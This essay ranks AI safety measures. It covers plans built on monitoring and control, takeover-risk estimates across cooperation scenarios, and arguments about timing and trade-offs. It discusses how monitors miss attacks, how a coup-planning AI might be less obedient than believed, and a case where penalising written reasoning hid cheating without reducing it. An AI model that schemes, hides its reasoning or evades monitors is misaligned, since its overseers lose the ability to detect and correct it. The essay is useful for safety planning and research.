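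None of the early steps is a catastrophe, and several are attempts to prevent one. Similarly, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how small disruptions could weaken a society until one more event makes it collapse. RAND (2026) says damaging AI incidents may become persistent, so a country's gains from AI would depend partly on how well it limits harm from accidents and misuse.

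A category this broad is almost impossible to test, since nearly any bad future would fit it. Societies also absorb many shocks without collapsing. The category does draw attention to general resilience, such as spare capacity, public trust, a safety net for people who lose their jobs and governments that don't abruptly reverse their policies. Barak thinks better technical safety would help too, because fewer incidents would mean fewer panics.

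### Very bad or existential

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), says that humanity could probably survive the other dangers of AI, including war, but that the harm from misaligned superintelligence would be irreversible. The claim about survival seems right for most wars and pandemics. MacAskill and Moorhouse think even a full nuclear exchange with today's weapons would be unlikely to cause a catastrophic nuclear winter. They are more worried about automated factories, which could make arsenals many times larger, and about armed drones so small that one for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar.

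Humanity could survive and still suffer a catastrophe if a few people ruled everyone else forever. Past tyrannies ended because rulers died, supporters changed sides or other countries defeated them. A regime with a 3% chance of falling each year has even odds of lasting about 23 years. If AI cut that chance to 0.01%, it would have even odds of lasting about 6,900 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse explain that a regime could lower its chance of falling by storing its values in AI systems, copying them unchanged, and using better surveillance to find opponents early. Such a regime would be an existential catastrophe if it ruled the world. If it ruled only one country, it would be terrible for the people there, but outsiders might still end it.

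A slow loss of human influence is the hardest danger to judge, because people might be rich and comfortable throughout and might not find out that it was permanent until they tried to change course.

### How the risks combine

Suppose there is a 20% chance of takeover by misaligned AI, a 10% chance that a few people seize permanent power and a 10% chance of a ruinous war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is

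1 − 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 35%

Perfectly obedient AI would remove the risk of an AI takeover, but a 19% risk of catastrophe would remain. If obedience also made it twice as likely that people would seize power, the remaining risk would be 28%, and solving alignment would remove only about a fifth of the total risk.

The three dangers are not fully independent. One may prevent another, since a group that already rules the world has no rival great power to fight. If no two could happen together, the total risk would be 40%. The dangers may also share a cause, such as a reckless race. Suppose the chance of such a race is 50%, the three dangers arise only if it happens, and each is then twice as likely as in the first calculation. The total risk is then about 31%, and an agreement that prevented the race would eliminate all of it.

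One danger can also lead to another. People who plan a coup with AI have to give it weapons and authority, and they can't ask many outsiders to check it. If the AI is less obedient than they think, it may already have most of what it needs to take over. A government that fears a rival's AI may put its own army under AI control, which makes a later coup easier.

### Why people can't leave it all to a superintelligence

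Besides weapons, tyranny and war, MacAskill and Moorhouse's "grand challenges" of rapid progress include the rights of AI systems that might be conscious, claims to resources in space, and damage to people's ability to reason together. For example, giving each conscious AI one vote could go badly wrong, because the systems that copied themselves fastest could outvote everyone else.

One argument for leaving all these problems until later is that a misaligned superintelligence would take over and make them irrelevant, while people could ask an aligned one to solve them. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some of the problems can wait. For instance, they see little value in preparing now for technology that reshapes people's preferences, because it will probably come late.

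But other problems will arise before AI can help with them. A group could seize a country using AI well short of superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this danger comes earlier than an AI takeover, because AI can seize power more easily with help from people who already have some. Any superintelligence the group later built would obey it. Some preparations are also slow for reasons AI can't do much about. Countries can take years to negotiate a treaty, and the officials in charge when superintelligence arrives may have taken office years earlier.

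Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win the AI race. Suppose a country has a 20% chance of winning and controlling everything, but could instead have a guaranteed 20% share. If the value of a share is its square root, the guarantee is worth about 0.45 and the gamble 0.2. A rival with an 80% chance of winning would also do better with a guaranteed 80% share, worth about 0.89, than with the gamble, worth 0.8. Both therefore have a reason to sign before the race is decided, but the winner no longer has that reason afterward.

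## How to rank the requirements

Trustworthy AI researchers, secure weights, extra time and protection against misuse all compete for the same money, skilled people and political attention, so funders and policy advisers have to choose which to put first. A measure might deserve priority because a plan would fail without it, because it would improve the odds most, because it suits the amount of cooperation people can expect, or because it takes years to prepare. The same measure can rank high by one of these standards and low by another.

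### What a plan could least do without

Hobbhahn's *What's the short timeline plan?* sorts its recommendations into two layers and compares the whole plan to giving a car brakes before thinking about seat belts or airbags.

Layer 1, which he considered essential, requires keeping the AI's written reasoning honest and readable. It also includes close monitoring, control, strong security, good evaluations and a much better understanding of why models scheme. Layer 2 contains better alignment training, fundamental research, openness about companies' safety plans, and a culture that puts safety first.

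Hobbhahn wanted companies to accept models that cost twice as much to run in ordinary use, and five times as much where the stakes are high, if that kept the models' reasoning readable. Monitoring would then be the main defence and control the backup. If the reasoning became unreadable, the two would swap roles. Evaluations belong in Layer 1 because a company can't tell whether its monitoring works without testing it. He guessed that building the tests would take at least as much work as building the monitors.

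Fundamental research includes interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, and scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI on work that people can't check. Hobbhahn wants this research to continue but thinks it is too risky to rely on working out the fundamentals first when time is short. Suppose a research programme would halve the risk of catastrophe if it succeeded, but has a 15% chance of producing a usable method within two years. Better monitoring would cut the risk by a fifth and has a 90% chance of being ready by then. The expected reduction in risk is 7.5% for the research and 18% for the monitoring. With ten years to work, the research might have a 60% chance of success, which would raise its expected reduction to 30% and put it ahead of monitoring.

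AI that can do research may change this again. Hobbhahn suggests that people might write a hundred project proposals before it arrives, for it to carry out.

Safety culture ranks lower partly because Hobbhahn doubts that companies can develop the culture he wants in time, though he thinks the outcome may depend on a few decisions made quickly and under pressure. He would settle for leaders who agree in advance on what evidence would make them pause, and who actively look for that evidence.

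Judging measures one at a time can also be misleading. In the earlier example, the risk of catastrophe was 1.6% with both monitoring and control, 8% with either one and 40% with neither. Suppose that stolen weights would also lead to catastrophe 10% of the time without good security, and never with it. Dropping security alone then raises the risk from 1.6% to about 11%, while dropping either monitoring or control raises it to 8%. Security therefore seems to matter most, but dropping both monitoring and control raises the risk to 40%. Hobbhahn avoids this mistake by putting all three in Layer 1.

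### How the measures fit together

Sometimes several conditions must all hold. Suppose a company needs secure weights, an honest AI and enough lead time, and the chances of these are 90%, 60% and 50%. If they are independent, the chance of success is

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 27%

Adding ten percentage points to the chance of secure weights raises this to 30%. Adding them to the chance of an honest AI raises it to 31.5%, and adding them to the chance of enough lead time raises it to 32.4%. An increase of the same size helps most when it goes to the least likely condition.

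When measures back each other up, the advice is the opposite, because the same improvement helps more when made to the stronger measure. Suppose one monitor misses 20% of attacks and another misses 50%. If their failures are independent, 10% of attacks get past both. Cutting the better monitor's miss rate by ten percentage points lowers that to 5%, while the same cut to the worse monitor's miss rate lowers it only to 8%. This is because ten points is half of what the better monitor misses but only a fifth of what the worse one misses.

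Cost can reverse either result. If improving the better monitor costs three times as much as improving the worse one, the company gets more for its money by improving the worse one. This is quite likely in practice, because a good monitor's remaining failures tend to be the hardest to fix.

The calculation also depends on whether the monitors miss the same attacks. If the worse monitor misses everything the better one does, 20% of attacks get past both, but none do if the two never miss the same attack. Finding out how failures overlap could therefore be more useful than improving either monitor. Hobbhahn wants experiments on this, such as comparisons of monitors that read a model's output with simple probes that read its internal state.

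Real plans usually combine the two structures. A company may need secure weights and at least one working monitor. With a 90% chance of security and the same two monitors, success is 81% likely. Raising the chance of security by ten points increases this to 90%, but raising the better monitor's chance of working by ten points increases it only to 85.5%. Karnofsky's *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* treats most measures like the monitors, while someone who thinks every condition must hold will worry most about the weakest one.

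A simpler method, recommended in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, is to prefer plans that depend on few conditions. The paper reads Barnett and Scher as favouring their "Off Switch" partly because it needs the fewest conditions and can succeed in several ways. Counting conditions is a useful start, but their difficulty matters too. A plan with two independent conditions, each 30% likely to be met, has a 9% chance of success, while a plan with five independent conditions, each 80% likely, has a 33% chance. The Off Switch may have few conditions, but one is government agreement, which may be hard to get.

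### How much cooperation to expect

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) ranks work by how much political will it needs. His five plans cover situations ranging from strong international cooperation to almost no effort. He estimates how likely each situation is and how likely misaligned AI would be to take over in it. Multiplying the two probabilities gives each situation's contribution to the total risk.

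| Plan | Who makes the effort | Time for safety work | Chance of this situation | Takeover risk | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many countries together | 10 years | 5% | 7% | 0.4% |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years | 10% | 13% | 1.3% |
| C | The leading company | 2–9 months | 25% | 20% | 5.0% |
| D | A small team inside a company | Little or none | 45% | 45% | 20.3% |
| E | Almost nobody | None | 15% | 75% | 11.3% |
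| **Total** | | | **100%** | | **38%** |

Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research and ranked second of 413 entries for the accuracy of his AI forecasts in 2025, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. That record only modestly supports these figures, because nobody has been able to score a forecast of AI takeover.

Plan D accounts for more than half of the total risk. Cutting its risk by a tenth, from 45% to 40.5%, would lower the total by two percentage points. The same proportional cut under Plans A and B combined would lower it by less than a fifth of a point. Plan E is more dangerous than Plan D, but almost nobody under Plan E would use safety research, so the main task there is to create some political will. Greenblatt therefore recommends working mostly on Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most.

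If a political campaign raised the probability of Plan A from 5% to 10% and lowered Plan D's by the same amount, the total risk would fall by 1.9 percentage points, almost as much as it would from cutting Plan D's risk by a tenth. The choice between technical and political work therefore depends on how hard each of these changes is to achieve, and the table doesn't include that information.

The researcher Charbel-Raphaël Segerie objected that 13% was too low for Plan B, in which the United States spends one to three years on safety without an agreement with China. Segerie asked what would stop China from catching up. Greenblatt suggested that the United States might sabotage Chinese AI companies, which has its own dangers. Segerie then asked the AI model Claude for a more accurate figure and got about 27%, though that wording encourages a different answer.

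Changing Plan B's risk to 27% adds only 1.4 percentage points to the total risk, because Plan B is unlikely. But the objection applies to the other plans too. Plan C has less time than Plan B and no more help from China, so it is probably no safer. Raising both plans' risk to 27% brings the total to about 41%.

Segerie also thinks AI is much more likely to bring extreme concentration of power or a gradual loss of human influence (roughly 40%) than a direct takeover (about 10% after safeguards). Someone who agreed would spend less effort on detecting scheming and more on making sure independent institutions can oversee whoever controls the AI.

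Greenblatt himself may have become more pessimistic. In 2025 he gave Plan C a 20% risk, but in their 2026 roadmap he and Larsen write that takeover is arguably Plan C's most likely outcome. The most likely outcome can still have a probability below 50%. But if Plan C's risk were 50%, Plan D could hardly be safer, and setting both at 50% would raise the total risk to 48%. Plan C's share of that total would double to about a quarter, which would strengthen the case for working on Plan C.

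A company's work under Plan C could also make Plan A or B possible. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of Greenblatt and Larsen's draft, lists several ways to use AI labour to gain time, including improving the technology for verifying treaties and demonstrating what dangerous AI can do. A more drastic option is for the leading company to stop making its AI more capable, let rivals overtake it, and give them whatever safety methods it develops. This would show governments that the company was serious. Greenblatt and Larsen think company leaders are very unlikely to agree to it, and rivals might not use the methods.

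Political will also affects which projects are worth starting. Greenblatt and Larsen discuss emulating human brains on computers, so that people could think as fast as AI and wouldn't have to trust its judgement. They guess, with very low confidence, that this would take three to five years of enormous effort once powerful AI was available. The work might fit into the ten years of Plan A, but they consider it very hard under Plan B and almost hopeless under Plan C.

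### What has to start soonest

Some measures have to start early even if they aren't the most important. Suppose a company can start one project now and another in a year. A secure site takes three years to build and a new monitoring system takes one. If dangerous AI arrives in three years, the company should start with the site so that both are ready in time. If it starts with monitoring, the site will be a year late.

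Starting with the site is risky, however, because if dangerous AI arrives in 18 months, the company will have neither the site nor monitoring. If it had started with monitoring, it would at least have that. If the two are equally valuable, and these are the only possible dates, the site should go first as long as the chance of the early date is below 50%. If monitoring is twice as valuable as the site, that threshold falls to a third.

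In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord gives more general reasons to do some work early and some late. One reason to wait is that distant dangers are hard to see clearly, so early research may address the wrong problem, or one that others would have solved anyway. But finding out that a field is heading in the wrong direction is more useful the sooner it happens, and so are training people and recruiting others to help. An hour spent building a movement early might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to happen in stages, so adding people at the end can't make up for a late start.

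Ord guessed that research on a specific danger could be worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. At the time, experts' median estimates for human-level AI were 2040 or 2050. He recommended putting more effort into growth and direction for the next decade, then shifting towards research on specific dangers. That decade is over, so his advice now favours more research on specific dangers than it did then.

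Long projects can still be worthwhile. Ord (2026), in *Broad Timelines*, argues that experts disagree too much for anyone to plan around a single date. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the pace of scientific progress. His median date for it is 2038, but he gives a one in five chance that it comes within five years, and his 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred. A book takes about five years to have a real effect, so it keeps about 80% of the value it would have with no deadline. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time after they account for the chance that transformative AI comes first.

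Even people known for expecting AI soon are often very uncertain about when it will arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has a median forecast of 2030 for AI that matches top human experts at nearly everything. Ord works out that this forecast implies a 28% chance of such AI during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next and 37% after that. On that forecast, a plan that depends on the present administration would probably come too early. By 2035, different companies might be leading and China's chip industry might be much stronger, so Ord wants some work that doesn't depend on the details of today's world.

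He also wants governments to give extra weight to early dates, because people would be least prepared then. But he worries about specialists, because he suspects they have gone beyond insuring against an early date and are betting on one.

Ord wrote this in March, before METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, but in July he still thought transformative AI was probably a decade away. Someone who gives a 60% chance that it comes within five years should value the book at 40% of its original worth instead of 80%. That drop is enough to change many people's plans, but a project that was three times as valuable as the alternatives would still be worth doing.

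Other measures need little preparation but get harder to introduce with time. In the July interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord called for an immediate ban on reasoning that people can't monitor. A ban would be much easier while companies still sell models that write their reasoning in words than after their best products depend on another kind of reasoning. Readable reasoning therefore ranks first by both Ord's standard and Hobbhahn's.

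### When one requirement gets in the way of another

A ranking is less useful if meeting one requirement makes another harder to meet. For example, training a model to resist users who try to trick it into helping with a weapon protects against misuse. Hobbhahn points out that it could also make the model less willing to accept correction, since the developer's own staff may need to override its refusals. He suggests leaving this training out of models that only trusted staff will use. That would make those models easier to correct, but a thief or dishonest employee would have a model that refused very little.

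Hobbhahn also suggests that once AI does most of the research, a company might reasonably dismiss its least trustworthy employees and give the others more computing power. This would leave fewer people who could act recklessly, but also fewer who could expose a plot by the company's leaders, who would presumably decide which employees counted as trustworthy.

In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak describes the broadest conflict of this kind, between restricting powerful AI and distributing it. Suppose a restriction lowers the risk of catastrophic misuse from 6% to 2%, but raises the risk that a few people seize power from 3% to 5%. The total risk falls from about 9% to about 7%. If the second risk rises to 8% instead, the total is about 10% and the restriction does more harm than good. Barak wants restrictions to address specific, measurable dangers, and he is wary of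 any that reduce competition between AI companies. In computer security, he would put at least as much effort into getting good AI to defenders as into keeping it from attackers.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan avoid part of this conflict by emphasising resilience, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. A hospital with good backups recovers from a cyberattack no matter who controls the best AI, and faster vaccine production also helps against natural pandemics. Resilience therefore ranks high for anyone unsure which danger will come first. It helps much less against a superintelligence that could find a way round every defence, so someone with MIRI's views would rank it far lower.

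Like a halt on training alone, an agreement to hold back AI software can make a later failure worse if computing power keeps growing. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares *AI 2040* (Plan A) to holding a fire outside a city while filling the city with wooden structures for studying the fire. If the fire then got in, it would spread much faster.

Suppose there is a 40% chance of losing control of the process without an agreement, and half of those cases end in catastrophe, so the risk of catastrophe is 20%. An agreement would lower the chance of losing control to 10%, but the extra computing power would mean 90% of those cases end in catastrophe. The risk would then be 9%, so the agreement would still be worthwhile. It would stop being worthwhile if the chance of losing control under it were above about 22%. Covering chips too would reduce this danger but make it harder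 to win support for the agreement.

### Can safety work make things worse?

All of these rankings assume that safety work usually reduces the danger. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) question this by imagining a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't save her, but it will help her climb higher and make her fall worse, so it would be kinder not to give it to her.

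They apply the same reasoning to AI with four premises:

1. AI will at some point fail badly, for example in a way that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power we should expect AI to have reached by then.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

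If all four are true, we shouldn't provide the safety measures. The reply to this argument has to meet a high standard. For example, suppose the damage from a failure starts at 1 and doubles every year. Without safety work, AI fails after two years and the damage is 4. With safety work, it fails after four years and the damage is 16. If the safety work has a 50% chance of preventing failure altogether, the expected damage is 8, which is still more than 4. The chance has to be above 75% to justify the safety work.

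Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne doubt that safety can improve this much, because every safeguard depends on fallible people and machines, such as the programmer who writes the safety code or the device that cuts the power. They add that safety requires precision, while a powerful system can do damage almost at random. Using AI to strengthen the safeguards might keep safety in balance with AI's power on average, but a brief lapse would be enough to cause disaster, and later lapses would be worse.

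Limiting the damage from a failure doesn't fully answer them either. They don't object to developing an antiviral drug against a virus that an AI is about to spread. But they think broader efforts to limit damage may also affect when failures happen, and even making the timing less predictable can be harmful. In the example, a failure certain to come after three years does damage of 8. If it is equally likely to come after one year or five, the average wait is the same, but the expected damage is 17.

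The argument is weaker if damage has a maximum, just as a fall from 200 feet is no worse than a fall from 100 feet if both are fatal. The philosophers accept that their argument would then apply only to failures below that maximum, though they think AI could do things worse than killing everyone. If a feedback loop in AI research took models from harmless to deadly within months, the first serious failure might kill everyone even without any safety work. Delaying that failure would then do no extra harm and might give people time to prevent it.

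Minimising the first disaster is also different from minimising the total harm. The paper considers a terrorist who plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. If we can save only the village, doing so raises the death toll of the first disaster from 2,000 to 30,000 but lowers the total from 432,000 to 430,000. The philosophers agree that we should obviously save the village, but reply that AI is different because the later disasters aren't certain. A small disaster might frighten people into preventing a larger one, and a good safety record might attract investment that brings the larger one sooner.

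Commenters on LessWrong raised other objections to Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne's paper. One asked whether it assumes its conclusion by treating failure as inevitable. The paper does give reasons to expect failure, but they are strongest over a very long period in which AI keeps getting more powerful. Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, makes a related criticism of *AI Survival Stories*, which Cappelen and Hawthorne wrote with Goldstein. Svarc argues that the paper doesn't show that extremely powerful AI would enter into a destructive conflict with humanity. If it wouldn't, AI may still fail in smaller ways, but the worst failures aren't inevitable.

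Another commenter, who works on alignment methods, thought the argument was a fair criticism of those methods but noted that companies seem to be rushing ahead without any promising ones. If so, withholding safety research would do little to slow them down. This answers only the worry that safety work encourages companies to build more powerful AI. Withholding the research could still make AI fail earlier, when it is weaker.

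The forum's most useful objection is that the paper leaves out pausing, which many people who worry about AI consider the main safety measure. Pausing or limiting capability keeps AI less powerful, so the paper's third premise is false for these measures. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne mention a ban on some AI research as a policy that might follow from their argument.

The argument is therefore most convincing against safety measures that remove small, visible failures and leave the cause in place. For example, Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning made cheating harder to see but no rarer, which could leave a company feeling safe enough to build a stronger model. The argument is weaker against evaluations and public incident reports, since they can reveal a fault while AI is still too weak to do much harm, provided the company stops to fix it.
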